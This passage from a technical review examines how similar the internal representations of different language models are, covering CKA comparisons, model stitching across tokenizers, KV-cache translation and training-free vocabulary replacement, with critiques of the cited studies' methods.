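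Some comparisons avoid the tokenizer problem by using models that share a tokenizer. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) broke hidden states down into features, directions that respond to particular concepts. They paired features from two models by how similarly they responded to the same tokens, and found that the paired features were related to one another in similar ways in both models, especially in middle layers.

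Their pairing method requires identical tokens, so they compared only models with the same tokenizer, such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The high similarity they found is therefore not evidence that representations agree across models with different tokenizers. Ognev and colleagues later avoided this restriction by matching shared token boundaries for four model families.

### Similar states, different answers

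Two models with highly similar hidden states may still use them differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They added two models of about 70 billion parameters to check some results at a larger scale. They compared hidden states at the last token of the prompt using CKA, and averaged the scores over all 91 pairs of the 14 models.

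For each model, Usama and Chang found the first layer at which a simple classifier could predict from the hidden states whether the answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The gap was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. They conclude that models encode questions similarly but produce answers differently.

The drop is not evidence that different tokenizers make late layers diverge. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version, which has the same architecture but different training. The two models' representations were similar at all depths on web text, but much less similar in the later layers on prompts that test instruction-following. Instruction tuning can therefore make late layers diverge on some prompts without any change of tokenizer. Usama and Chang used reasoning problems rather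 than instruction-following prompts, but their 14 models were tuned in various ways, which may have had a similar effect.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. Elsewhere, Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision point. They did not correct CKA for width, and with only 800 problems the chance level could be substantial. Since the later layers scored only 0.274, the chance level must be well below the table's values for random vectors, but it is unclear how far below.

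Untrained models pose a bigger problem for claims about convergence. With random weights, the same 14 designs had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training. The mutual nearest neighbour score was also higher before training, at 0.592 against 0.435. Its chance level is about 0.01, so the width problem can't explain this result. Usama and Chang attribute the agreement to the design that all transformers share.

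Shared wording probably also contributes. An untrained model gives every token a random vector and mixes them, so two problems with many words in common should end up close to each other under any reasonable tokenizer. If so, models with different tokenizers can have matching neighbours even before training, and a study of trained models needs an untrained baseline as well as the one from shuffled texts. The diagonal on web text is harder to explain by shared wording, because the neighbours there change from layer to layer.

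The CKA of 0.000 between models at the embedding layer probably does not reflect a difference in tokenizers, although Usama and Chang attribute it to the models' different vocabularies. Unrelated vectors would normally score above zero with this version of CKA, but the score would be exactly zero if every prompt ended with the same token, as prompts in a fixed chat format do. Every problem would then have the same embedding at the last position, and subtracting the average would leave nothing to compare.

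Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. A high CKA therefore does not necessarily mean that the models can solve the problems.

Finally, they trained a classifier to predict from one model's states whether it would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that carried this information changed 1.5% of the models' answers, or 5.5% in a test with more problems. The models shared some information about whether they would be right, but hardly used it to answer. A similarity score cannot detect whether models use the information they share, because it only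 compares how their states are arranged.

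## Stitching: running one model's hidden states through another

Stitching directly tests whether one model can use another's hidden states. The first layers of a source model process a text, a small map translates the resulting hidden states, and the remaining layers of a target model finish the computation. If the joined model still predicts text well, the source's hidden states contained the information the target's later layers use, in a form the map could translate.

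### Fitting the map

The map is usually affine, so it turns a source state $h$ into $Mh+c$. The cheapest way to fit it is by least squares. The researcher runs both models on the same texts, matches positions, and chooses $M$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\sum_i\lVert Mh_i+c-h'_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert M\rVert_F^2$$

where $h_i$ and $h'_i$ are the two models' states at the $i$-th matched position. The second term is a small penalty that keeps the entries of $M$ from growing too large, and a fit with this penalty is called ridge regression. The alternative is end-to-end training, which adjusts the map until the joined model predicts the next token as well as possible.

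End-to-end training is weaker evidence that two models are alike, because the map can learn part of the task or produce states that the target never produces on its own. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which stitching succeeded even between images and recordings of birdsong. Least squares gives errors the same weight whether or not they affect the target's output, so a good fit can still give a poor joined model. Both methods are best judged by comparing the joined model's performance with that of each model alone.

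Both models also have to stay frozen. In *Look Ahead Text Understanding and LLM Stitching*, Jiang and Li (2024) connected GPT-2 to BERT, which has a different tokenizer, to predict which section of a paper the next sentence would belong to. They trained both models along with the connection, so their results don't show whether the models' states were compatible before training.

Different tokenizers cause an extra problem in the middle layers, because the target's remaining layers use attention and need a state at every position. For "unbelievable results", model B needs five states, but model A supplies only three. This problem disappears after the last layer, because the output head processes one state at a time.

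### The cost of a stitch when the tokenizers match

Any loss from stitching models with different tokenizers has to be compared with the loss from stitching models that share a tokenizer. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined small and large models from the same series with affine maps, fitted by least squares plus a penalty that encouraged the maps in the two directions to undo each other. The table gives the average loss per token on web text, in natural-log units.

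| Models and layers joined | Small alone | Large alone | Small → large | Large → small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (3), Pythia-160M (4) | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small (6), GPT-2 medium (10) | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B (20), Gemma-2-9B (33) | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the smaller model limits the joined model's performance. This fits GPT-2, where the small-to-large stitch predicted almost exactly as well as the small model alone. The other five joined models did worse than both of their component models, so the translation must also have lost something. For Gemma, the small-to-large stitch had a loss 0.92 higher than the large model alone, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.5.

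Kotama and colleagues stitched together Pythia-6.9B, a transformer, and RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent network. The two models share a tokenizer, and both have 32 layers and hidden states of the same width. Kotama and colleagues trained one small nonlinear network, the adapter, to translate between the models' hidden states at any layer, and fitted affine maps for comparison. On the science questions of ARC-Easy, where guessing scores about 25%, Pythia alone scored 65.3% and RWKV alone scored 61.8%.

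| Layers run in the first model | Pythia → RWKV, adapter | Pythia → RWKV, affine | RWKV → Pythia, adapter | RWKV → Pythia, affine | Pythia stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.2% | 60.2% | 59.6% | 41.9% | 26.8% |
| 9 | 57.3% | 56.0% | 59.0% | 43.1% | 29.7% |
| 17 | 57.5% | 57.5% | 48.6% | 34.8% | 40.6% |
| 25 | 59.6% | 59.2% | 47.0% | 39.4% | 57.5% |

In the last column, Pythia's state goes from the given layer straight to Pythia's own final normalization and output head. After five layers, this scores close to chance. When the state is instead translated and run through the other 27 layers from RWKV, the score is 62.2%, so those layers account for most of the score above chance.

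When Pythia's hidden states feed into RWKV, an affine map does nearly as well as the adapter, even halfway through the network. In the other direction, it does much worse. The quality of the fit doesn't explain this difference, because in both directions affine maps predict about half of the variation in the other model's states on new text.

The joined models also do worse on ordinary text than their scores on the questions suggest. On Wikipedia articles, the best adapter stitch had a perplexity of 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV and 16.2 for Pythia. Fitting an affine map to Wikipedia text instead reduced this to 21.7. A stitched model can therefore predict text much less well than the original models, even when their tokenizers, depths and widths all match.

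Stitching worked even though CKA between the original hidden states was low, averaging 0.05 for layers with the same number and 0.03 for all other pairs. A low CKA therefore does not rule out a usable map from one model's hidden states to the other's.

### Final hidden states and different tokenizers

Gorbett and Jana stitched models with different tokenizers by fitting affine maps between their final hidden states on 4,000 examples. They then passed the translated state to the target model's output head. They tested 34 pairs of instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

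In this design the source does nearly all the computation. If $W_u$ is the target's output head, the scores are

$$W_u(Mh+c)=(W_uM)\,h+W_uc$$

so the map and the head together act as a new output head on the source model. The experiment tests whether the source's final state contains, in linear form, the information needed to predict the next token of another vocabulary. It doesn't test whether the models compute in the same way.

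The first task was 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The joined model had to write the letter of the answer.

| Source → target | Source alone | Target alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3-8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Gemma-3-270M | 70% | 22% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B → Gemma-3-270M | 58% | 22% | 49% |
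| Llama-3.2-1B → Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 70% | 28% |

Gorbett and Jana emphasise that mapping from a strong model to a weak one works much better than the reverse. Much of this difference follows from the experiment's design, since a weak source model gets fewer answers right to begin with. But the strong source's score also dropped less from its original level. Qwen's score fell by two points with either target, while the one-billion-parameter Llama's fell by 14 in the reverse direction.

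These numbers are imprecise. In a second experiment with the same kind of map, also fitted on 4,000 MMLU questions, Llama to Qwen scored 58% instead of 48%, and Qwen to Llama 70% instead of 68%. Gorbett and Jana don't explain the difference, but chance could account for it, since each score is based on 100 questions and has a standard error of about five points. In the second experiment, both joined models scored exactly as well as their sources, so there was no extra loss in accuracy when going from weak to strong.

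They also mapped vectors between commercial and open embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and gave the mapped vectors to a classifier trained on the target model's vectors. Accuracy on sorting encyclopedia entries by topic fell from about 99% to between 98.6% and 98.9%. With one vector per text, there are no tokens to match, but the test is easy because a topic classifier uses only a few directions of the vector.

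### Does tokenizer overlap predict success?

Writing whole answers was harder. Gorbett and Jana gave the joined models 100 instructions and had two language models score the responses from 1 to 10. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the scores correlated at *r* = 0.898 with the exact match rate, the share of tokens that match at corresponding positions. They correlated at *r* = 0.822 with vocabulary overlap, the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two vocabularies combined. Gorbett and Jana conclude that tokenizer compatibility largely determines whether a stitch can generate text.

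They list the scores of 18 of these pairs, which fall into four groups.

| Exact match rate | Pairs | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3 | 4.07 to 4.68 |
| 0.925 | 5 | 3.90 to 4.47 |
| 0.64 to 0.67 | 4 | 4.21, 4.13, 3.94 and 1.86 |
| 0.15 to 0.24 | 6 | 1.13 to 1.89 |

The correlation across these 18 pairs is 0.91, but it comes almost entirely from the gap between successes and failures. It is 0.38 among the 11 successes and 0.39 among the seven failures, and with so few pairs, neither can be distinguished from zero. Dividing the pairs by score lowers both figures somewhat, but the table shows no sign of a steady improvement with overlap. Qwen to Llama scored 4.47, within the range of pairs with identical tokenizers.

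All six pairs with low match rates have either a Gemma-3 model or Mistral-7B as the target, so some other property of these targets could be the cause. A test with a large Gemma source and a large Gemma target would help separate the two explanations, but Gorbett and Jana list none. Their only Gemma-to-Gemma pairs start from the 270-million-parameter model, which failed with every target.

Gorbett and Jana write that successes have match rates of at least 0.67 and failures at most 0.24, but their data include exceptions. The stitch from Mistral-Nemo to Llama-3-8B succeeded with a match rate of 0.637. The stitch from Mistral-Nemo to Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.13, while the reverse stitch scored 1.86. Tokenizer overlap can't explain this difference because it is the same in both directions. The target's tokenizer can't explain it either, because Apertus-8B has almost exactly the same vocabulary as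 Mistral-Nemo, yet a stitch from Qwen2.5-7B to Apertus scored 3.94.

The two measures of overlap may also exaggerate how differently tokenizers split text. Gemma-3 and Qwen3, for example, have a low match rate, but Yang and colleagues' counts show that they split most text in the same places. Vocabulary overlap counts rare tokens as much as common ones. In *XBridge* (2026), which passes information between models through their hidden states, Qwen2.5's vocabulary contained only 32.2% of Mistral-7B's tokens, but these shared tokens covered 87.8% of the tokens in a sample of questions. Llama-3.1 shared 85.4% of its vocabulary with Qwen2.5, and those tokens covered 97.1%.

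Vocabulary overlap was also a weak predictor of how much performance a model kept when researchers replaced its vocabulary and trained it further. In *TokAlign++* (2026), Pythia kept 98.3% of its performance with Gemma's vocabulary, which overlapped with its own by 6%, and 99.4% with Llama-3's, which overlapped by 33%. It kept only 96.2% with Llama-2's smaller vocabulary, despite an overlap of 28%.

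Gorbett and Jana's results show at least that a large source model can sometimes write coherent text through the output head of a model with a different tokenizer. The quality is modest, with the best joined models scoring 4 to 5, compared with 6.5 to 7 for large models alone and 4.0 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Even the three pairs with matching tokenizers scored below 4.7, so most of the quality lost in the successful pairs comes from the stitching rather than the change of tokenizer.

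### Reading another model's tokens

The Gemma results point to a problem specific to generating text. On the MMLU questions, the head of Gemma-3-270M turned Qwen's states into the right letters nearly as often as Qwen's own head did. Larger Gemma targets paired with other sources produced incoherent text. This is not a clean comparison, because the models differ. But the MMLU test ends after one letter from A to D, which is a single token in most vocabularies, while a longer answer requires the source to read every token that the target's head has produced.

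Suppose model A is the source, model B is the target, and the text so far is "un". A's hidden state predicts "believable", and the map translates it into a state from which B's head correctly produces [bel]. A now has to continue from "unbel". If its vocabulary has no [bel], its tokenizer splits the new letters into smaller tokens, such as [b][el]. In A's training text, "unbelievable" was always [un][believable], so A has rarely or never been trained on [un][b][el] followed by "ievable". It may therefore give the right continuation almost no probability, as GPT-2 did after the stray space in the proverb about the one-eyed man.

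The map was also never fitted on a state like this one, because A never had a state after "unbel" in the text used to fit the map. A mistake here becomes part of the text that both models have to continue from.

The joined program could also convert all the text back to characters after each step and retokenize it for A. A would then get the canonical tokenization of "unbel", but that tokenization would still be unfamiliar, and earlier tokens might change as the word grows. Gorbett and Jana don't describe how they return the new tokens to the source. Some of their sample outputs contain broken words such as "Compani on" and "C at s", which could come from the problem described here or from how the program joined the pieces.

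Measuring the joined model's loss on existing text would let the source model read every text in its own canonical tokenization. This would distinguish errors caused by badly translated hidden states from errors caused by the source having to read another model's tokens.

### The failed middle layers

Gorbett and Jana also varied the depth of the stitch between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. At about one quarter, one half and three quarters of the depth, the joined models scored 0% on MMLU in both directions. One layer before the end, Qwen to Llama scored 67% and Llama to Qwen still scored 0%. At the last layer, they scored 70% and 58% respectively. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models are compatible only in the final one or two layers, and that this compatibility is not evidence of shared reasoning.

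The experiment can't support a conclusion about middle layers, because Gorbett and Jana almost certainly didn't run the target model's remaining layers after the stitch. They write that they generated text "through the target LM head", and never mention running those layers. For the stitch at one quarter of the depth, they fitted a map from layer 7 of Qwen to layer 8 of Llama. If they skipped the later layers, even a perfect map would give Llama's output head a state from Llama's layer 8, but that head was trained on states from layer 32.

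When Pythia was stopped after 17 of its 32 layers, its own output head scored 40.6% on ARC-Easy, and adding 15 layers from RWKV raised the score to 57.5%. Pythia alone also scored 57.5% when stopped after 25 layers, so skipping layers doesn't always reduce the score to zero. But that test only compared the probabilities of given answers, while Gorbett and Jana's models had to write a letter. Guessing among four letters would score about 25%, so a score of zero means the joined models hardly ever wrote a valid answer.

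The missing control is to pass the target model's own states from the same layers to its output head. If Qwen's head also fails on Qwen's own state one layer before the end, we can't conclude anything about Llama from the 0% result for Llama to Qwen at that depth.

Gorbett and Jana rule out a poor fit because the residual was about 10⁻¹² at every depth, and they say that the maps fitted the training pairs "to machine precision". But that residual can't be the difference between the translated and real states. They had about 1.55 million pairs, and with Qwen as the source, the map has only 3,585 adjustable numbers for each coordinate of the target state. With so many more pairs than parameters, an exact fit would require Llama's states to be an exact affine function of Qwen's.

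The results at the last layer contradict this. If the translated states were identical to Llama's, the joined model would give Llama's answers and score about 58%, but it scored 70%, the same as Qwen. Gorbett and Jana themselves report a loss of about 0.87 on test data, and a higher loss on training data, for a map from Olmo-3-7B to Llama-3-8B.

The residual more likely measures how accurately the computer solved the equation for the best map. If the columns of $H$ and $H'$ hold the source and target states, and we leave out the constant, this equation is

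$$M(HH^{\top}+\lambda I)=H'H^{\top}$$

A computer can find the best map between two models' hidden states to 12 decimal places even when that map translates them poorly. This precision therefore shows that the solver worked, but not whether middle layers are easy or hard to translate.

### Translating the middle layers

Better evidence comes from research on saving computation when several models process the same text. For each token, every layer of a transformer computes a key and a value from the hidden state that enters the layer. The key is used to compute how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. The model stores these keys and values in its KV cache. Translating one model's cache into another's is therefore much like stitching the two models at every layer at once.

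In *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs*, Yun, Lim and colleagues (2026) translated key-value caches between frozen Llama, Qwen and Ministral models with different tokenizers. The source model processed the question, and the target model answered from the translated cache without processing the question itself. Their method, HeteroFold, uses affine maps to predict each target layer's keys and values from the source layer at the same relative depth and the layers four before and four after it.

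They matched tokens at shared boundaries. Where only the target had a boundary, they reused the source's state from the last shared one. In the example, B's positions after "unbel" and "unbeliev" would both receive A's state after "un", and the position after "unbelievable" would receive A's state after the whole word. Positions before the first shared boundary receive the state of the source's first token, which may cover letters that the target has not reached. At all other positions, the target gets no information from later letters, unlike with Gorbett and Jana's rule.

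The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions where guessing scores about 25%. Yun and colleagues used the ridge maps, a simpler linear method, for comparison.

| Source → target | Ridge, same token number | Ridge, shared boundaries | HeteroFold | Target reads the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B → Llama-3.1-8B | 24.4% | 76.8% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B → Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | 88.3% | 90.4% | 82.8% |
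| Llama-3.1-8B → Qwen3-4B | 26.6% | 74.3% | 77.1% | 87.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B → Qwen3-4B | 42.2% | 88.1% | 89.0% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-4B → Ministral-3-14B | 26.5% | 84.1% | 85.5% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B → Ministral-3-14B | 22.7% | 75.1% | 81.1% | 92.7% |

The ridge maps performed close to chance in five of the six directions when tokens were paired by position in the sequence. The same kind of map worked in all six when tokens were paired at shared boundaries. A researcher who ignored the difference in tokenizers could easily have concluded that the models' internal states were incompatible.

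Llama did better with Ministral's translated cache than when it processed the question itself. The cache must therefore contain some of what Ministral had computed, perhaps including the answer. Yun and colleagues translated all layers together, so late layers may have contributed much of this information, and the scores do not show that each middle layer translates well.

A test of exact content gave less favourable results. Llama was asked to repeat 100 maths problems that it had received only through Ministral's cache. Its answers had 83% word overlap with the originals, but it repeated only 16 problems exactly.

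Results on longer texts show roughly how much performance drops when the target comes from a different model family. On HotpotQA, where answers depend on facts from several passages, translation from Qwen3-4B to larger Qwen models kept 92% and 87% of the score the target got by reading the text itself. Translation from Qwen3-4B to Llama and Ministral kept 67% and 66%. The tokenizer accounts for at most part of this gap, because the families also differ in architecture and training.

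Gemma was the most frequent target among Gorbett and Jana's failures, but it worked as a target in a later study. In *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) translated caches among Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and Qwen3, using several small networks and a mechanism that chooses between them for each token. On three question sets, Gemma averaged 43.3% with Llama's translated cache and 41.0% with Qwen's, compared with 43.4% with its own. Llama's average fell more, from 67.4% with its own cache to 57.2% with Gemma's.

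These maps are nonlinear, and Lee and colleagues trained them partly on the target model's predictions, so their success is weaker evidence that the original states were alike. The target model also read the final prompt itself. But low vocabulary overlap doesn't make translation impossible.

Stitching can also be done without matching tokens one to one. In *Swarm Telepathy* (2026), each token of the target model can attend to any source token that ends at the same character or earlier. This handles every difference in token boundaries, but the added attention has to learn which states to combine, so a good result is weaker evidence that the two models' hidden states were similar.

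### Similar at every depth, but costly to join

Wolfram and Schein found that models from different makers agree on nearest neighbours at matching relative depths throughout the network. This is compatible with Gorbett and Jana's zeros, because a middle-layer state can resemble another model's state at the same depth and still be useless to an output head. The translated caches support this explanation.

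Neighbour agreement is also a weaker condition than a good stitch because it ignores exact distances and directions. Wolfram and Schein compared only the last token of each text, whereas a stitch has to translate states throughout the text, including those in the middle of words, where tokenizer differences matter most. The affine maps between RWKV and Pythia missed about half of the variation even with identical tokens.

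The best match isn't always at exactly the same relative depth either. Behnam, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeKV*, found exceptions even between models from the same family with the same tokenizer, so they combined several neighbouring layers. Yun and colleagues raised ARC-Challenge accuracy from 66.9% to 77.1% when mapping from Llama to Qwen by using three source layers instead of one.

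The position of the stitch matters even when the states are equally similar at every depth. A layer adds an update to the state it receives. If changing the state by a small distance changes this update by at most $\delta$ times that distance, an error can grow by a factor of up to $1+\delta$ per layer. Over $n$ layers, this gives

$$\text{final error}\le(1+\delta)^n\times\text{error at the stitch}$$

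With $\delta=0.1$, an error could grow almost tenfold over 24 layers, but only about twofold over eight. Later layers can also correct errors, and a late stitch leaves fewer layers to do so. Lee and colleagues saw both effects when they translated part of GPT-2's cache back into GPT-2. The loss was highest when they translated the first or last layers and lowest in between. Differences in tokenizer or training could not have caused this pattern, because the source and target were the same model.

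None of these studies fits an affine map at a single middle layer between models with different tokenizers, runs all the remaining layers of the target, and measures the loss on existing text. Doing this at every depth, with a pair that shares a tokenizer as a control, would most directly test whether middle layers agree closely enough for one model to use the other's states.

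## Giving a trained model a new vocabulary

Vocabulary replacement changes a model's tokenizer but keeps its inner layers, unlike stitching, which combines the layers of two models. The purpose is usually to let the model handle a particular language or type of text in fewer tokens. The old input embeddings and output vectors (the rows of the output head) no longer match the vocabulary, so the developer has to find new ones for every new token. How well the old layers then work indicates how much they depend on the tokens they were trained on.

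### Copying, averaging and weighting

The simplest method copies the vectors of all tokens that exist in both vocabularies. It then splits every other token $t$ with the old tokenizer and averages the vectors of the resulting pieces $s_1,\dots,s_N$:

$$e_{\text{new}}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_{\text{old}}(s_i)$$

If the old tokenizer splits the Portuguese token [ várias] ("several") into [ v][á][rias], the token's new embedding is the average of the three pieces' embeddings. This average doesn't depend on the order of the pieces, and two of them occur in many unrelated words.

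Averaged vectors also tend to be too short. For example, the average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 0.71. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026), which compares ways of adding Hindi tokens to a model, corrects the length of the new input vectors but leaves the output vectors unscaled to keep the output scores stable.

Averaging works less well for output vectors. If $h$ is the final hidden state and $w_i$ the old output vector of piece $i$, the new token's score is

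$$h\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i h\cdot w_i$$

Suppose that just before "várias" the old model gives [ v] a score of 8, [á] −1 and [rias] −4. The new token then scores 1, their average. But its probability should be roughly that of [ v], times that of [á] after [ v], times that of [rias] after both. The low scores of [á] and [rias] only mean that neither is likely to be the next token, so they shouldn't lower the whole word's score.

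Two older methods compute a new token's vector as a weighted average of old tokens' vectors, using nonnegative weights that sum to one. WECHSEL (2022) takes the weights from word vectors in two languages, aligned with a bilingual dictionary, so that each new token is built from old tokens with similar meanings. FOCUS (2023) copies the vectors of tokens that both vocabularies share and builds the others from them. Its weights come from a separate set of vectors trained on text split by the new tokenizer. Both methods were meant as starting points for further training.

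### Zero-shot tokenizer transfer

In *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024) pursued the harder goal of switching a model to any tokenizer with no further training. They trained a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. For each new token, the hypernetwork receives the old embeddings of the token's pieces. For [ várias], these are the same three vectors the averaging method uses. Three transformer layers combine them, and two separate final layers produce the input embedding and the output vector. Unlike an average, the hypernetwork can account for the order of the pieces and treat input and output differently.

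To prepare it for unfamiliar tokenizers, Minixhofer and Ponti's team created a new random one at every training step:

1. Count all substrings, up to a maximum length, in a pool of recent training texts.
2. Add random noise to the frequencies and keep the 32,768 substrings with the highest scores as the vocabulary.
3. Build a unigram tokenizer from these scores and use it to split the current batch of texts.
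4. Run the language model with the hypernetwork's vectors for this vocabulary, and adjust only the hypernetwork to reduce the loss.

The full loss is

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{LM}}\big(T(x);H_\theta,\psi\big)+\frac{\alpha}{|V\cap V_{\text{old}}|}\sum_{t\in V\cap V_{\text{old}}}\lVert H_\theta(t)-e_{\text{old}}(t)\rVert$$

Here $T$ is the random tokenizer, $V$ its vocabulary, $\psi$ the frozen inner weights and $H_\theta(t)$ the hypernetwork's output for token $t$. The first term is the usual prediction loss. The second, weighted by $\alpha=0.5$, keeps the new vectors of shared tokens close to their old ones. Without it, training diverged for a version of GPT-2 with separate input and output vectors. For the first 10,000 of the 200,000 training steps, the hypernetwork was trained only to reproduce the old embeddings.

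The main test gave Mistral-7B the tokenizer of GPT-2 for five English benchmarks and that of the code model StarCoder for programming tasks.

| Mistral-7B | English average | Code average |
|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Original tokenizer, 800 million more training tokens | 76.8% | 26.7% |
| FOCUS, untrained | 55.6% | 13.3% |
| Hypernetwork, untrained | 73.0% | 23.2% |
| FOCUS, 800 million training tokens | 68.7% | 22.6% |
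| Hypernetwork, 800 million training tokens | 74.9% | 27.6% |

The hypernetwork preserved most of the model's English performance without changing the inner layers. The brief further training also changed those layers, so the last two rows are weaker evidence of what the old layers can do. Even after that training, the model scored 54.4% on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, down from 59.6% originally.

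The hypernetwork's vectors also work in fine-tuned versions of the model, because fine-tuning barely changes the embeddings. The embeddings of Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version had an average cosine similarity of 0.986. Minixhofer and colleagues put the vectors made for the base model and GPT-2's tokenizer directly into the tuned model. Its score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, fell from 7.33 to 6.56, compared with 5.03 for FOCUS. The score rose to as much as 6.82 when they used the further-trained vectors and added part of the base model's weight changes from that training to the tuned model.

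Another experiment raises doubts about copying the embeddings of shared tokens. Minixhofer and colleagues kept GPT-2's vocabulary but changed the rule for choosing among the possible ways to split text into tokens. The loss rose from 0.930 to 1.005 bits per character with GPT-2's own embeddings, but only to 0.964 with the hypernetwork's. This fits the theory of perfect predictors, in which the same token can mean something different under another tokenizer.

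### Rebuilding tokens from shared ones

Goddard and Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, need no hypernetwork, but they do need a second model, the donor, that already uses the new tokenizer. They describe a new token's donor embedding as a combination of a few shared tokens, then apply the same coefficients to the shared tokens' embeddings in the receiving model:

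$$e^{\text{donor}}(t)\approx\sum_{j\in A}\alpha_j\,e^{\text{donor}}(j)\quad\Rightarrow\quad e_{\text{new}}(t)=\sum_{j\in A}\alpha_j\,e_{\text{old}}(j)$$

Orthogonal matching pursuit chooses the set $A$ one token at a time:

1. Start with the donor embedding of the new token as the remainder.
2. Add the shared token whose donor embedding has the largest inner product with the remainder, ignoring its sign.
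3. Refit the coefficients of all the chosen tokens by least squares.
4. Subtract the resulting combination from the donor embedding to get the new remainder, and repeat until $A$ has $k$ tokens.

For [ várias] and $k=8$, Goddard and Neto list this result:

| Shared token | Coefficient | Shared token | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ varias] | 0.208 | [ários] | 0.097 |
| [ varios] | 0.161 | [ various] | 0.090 |
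| [ diversas] | 0.151 | [ uma] | 0.089 |
| [ muit] | 0.125 | [ Brief] | −0.077 |

Averaging the pieces uses only the spelling of [ várias]. Matching pursuit finds its unaccented form, related Spanish and English words, and a Portuguese synonym, because the donor model learned a vector for the whole word. Matching pursuit also selects [ Brief], which has no obvious connection to [ várias] but reduces the remaining error.

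The coefficients carry over if some linear map $U$ takes the donor's embeddings approximately to the receiving model's. In that case,

$$\sum_j\alpha_j\,e_{\text{old}}(j)\approx U\sum_j\alpha_j\,e^{\text{donor}}(j)\approx U\,e^{\text{donor}}(t)$$

The new vector is then close to where the token would lie in the receiving model's embedding space. Success is therefore some evidence that two separately trained models arrange their embeddings similarly, but it is not evidence about their inner layers.

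Goddard and Neto tested three combinations without training. The table compares matching pursuit ($k=64$) with giving each new token a vector of zeros. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model and new tokenizer | Test | Original | Matching pursuit | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B, Llama 3's | MMLU | 64.5% | 62.2% | 58.5% |
| | GSM8K | 55.9% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 1B, Qwen2.5's | MMLU | 36.7% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
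| | GSM8K | 6.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo's | MMLU | 72.0% | 70.6% | 68.7% |
| | GSM8K | 82.6% | 78.0% | 77.8% |

The zeros, an important control, did just as well as matching pursuit in the small Llama model, whose vocabulary overlaps with Qwen's by about 86%. The benchmarks evidently use few of the new tokens, so that model's high MMLU score is weak evidence for the method. Mistral NeMo provides better evidence. Its loss on Wikipedia text rose from 0.53 to 0.74 bits per byte with matching pursuit, but to 0.99 with zeros. FOCUS did far worse, at 5.84, and its MMLU score was below chance.

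*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used matching pursuit to replace the 151,000-token vocabulary of three Qwen3 models with 49,000 tokens chosen for Portuguese. The models kept much of their performance on the paper's harder benchmarks but lost more on easier ones that depend on predicting text well.

### A dictionary between two vocabularies

*TokAlign* (2025) treats the two vocabularies like two languages and looks for a translation of each token. It splits one large corpus with both tokenizers and trains a set of vectors on each version using GloVe, an algorithm that gives similar vectors to tokens that occur near the same other tokens. Each new token then gets the input and output vectors of the old token whose GloVe vector is most similar to its own.

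Vectors from separate training runs have arbitrary coordinates, so comparing them directly can fail. *TokAlign++* therefore uses VecMap, a method for finding word translations that fits a linear map between the two sets of vectors and improves it using the matches found so far. It also corrects for "hubs", tokens that lie close to a great many others. For two mapped vectors $x$ and $y$, the similarity is

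$$\mathrm{CSLS}(x,y)=2\cos(x,y)-r(x)-r(y)$$

where $r$ is a vector's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other vocabulary.

In the paper's main test without training, Gemma's tokenizer replaced Pythia-1B's. The table compares the model's average accuracy on six English benchmarks under different ways of matching tokens.

| Matching method | No examples in prompt | Five examples | Initial training loss |
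|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.55% | 49.37% | – |
| Cosine similarity | 36.83% | 37.43% | 10.73 |
| CSLS alone | 38.11% | 37.04% | 7.49 |
| MUSE, another translation method | 42.87% | 42.37% | 4.51 |
| VecMap | 45.87% | 45.38% | 4.15 |

*TokAlign++* reports that VecMap recovered 92.25% of the original model's performance. That figure includes what random guessing would score, which averages 37.5% on these benchmarks. Cosine similarity did no better than guessing, yet it recovered 75% by the same calculation. VecMap kept about two thirds of the original model's lead over guessing.

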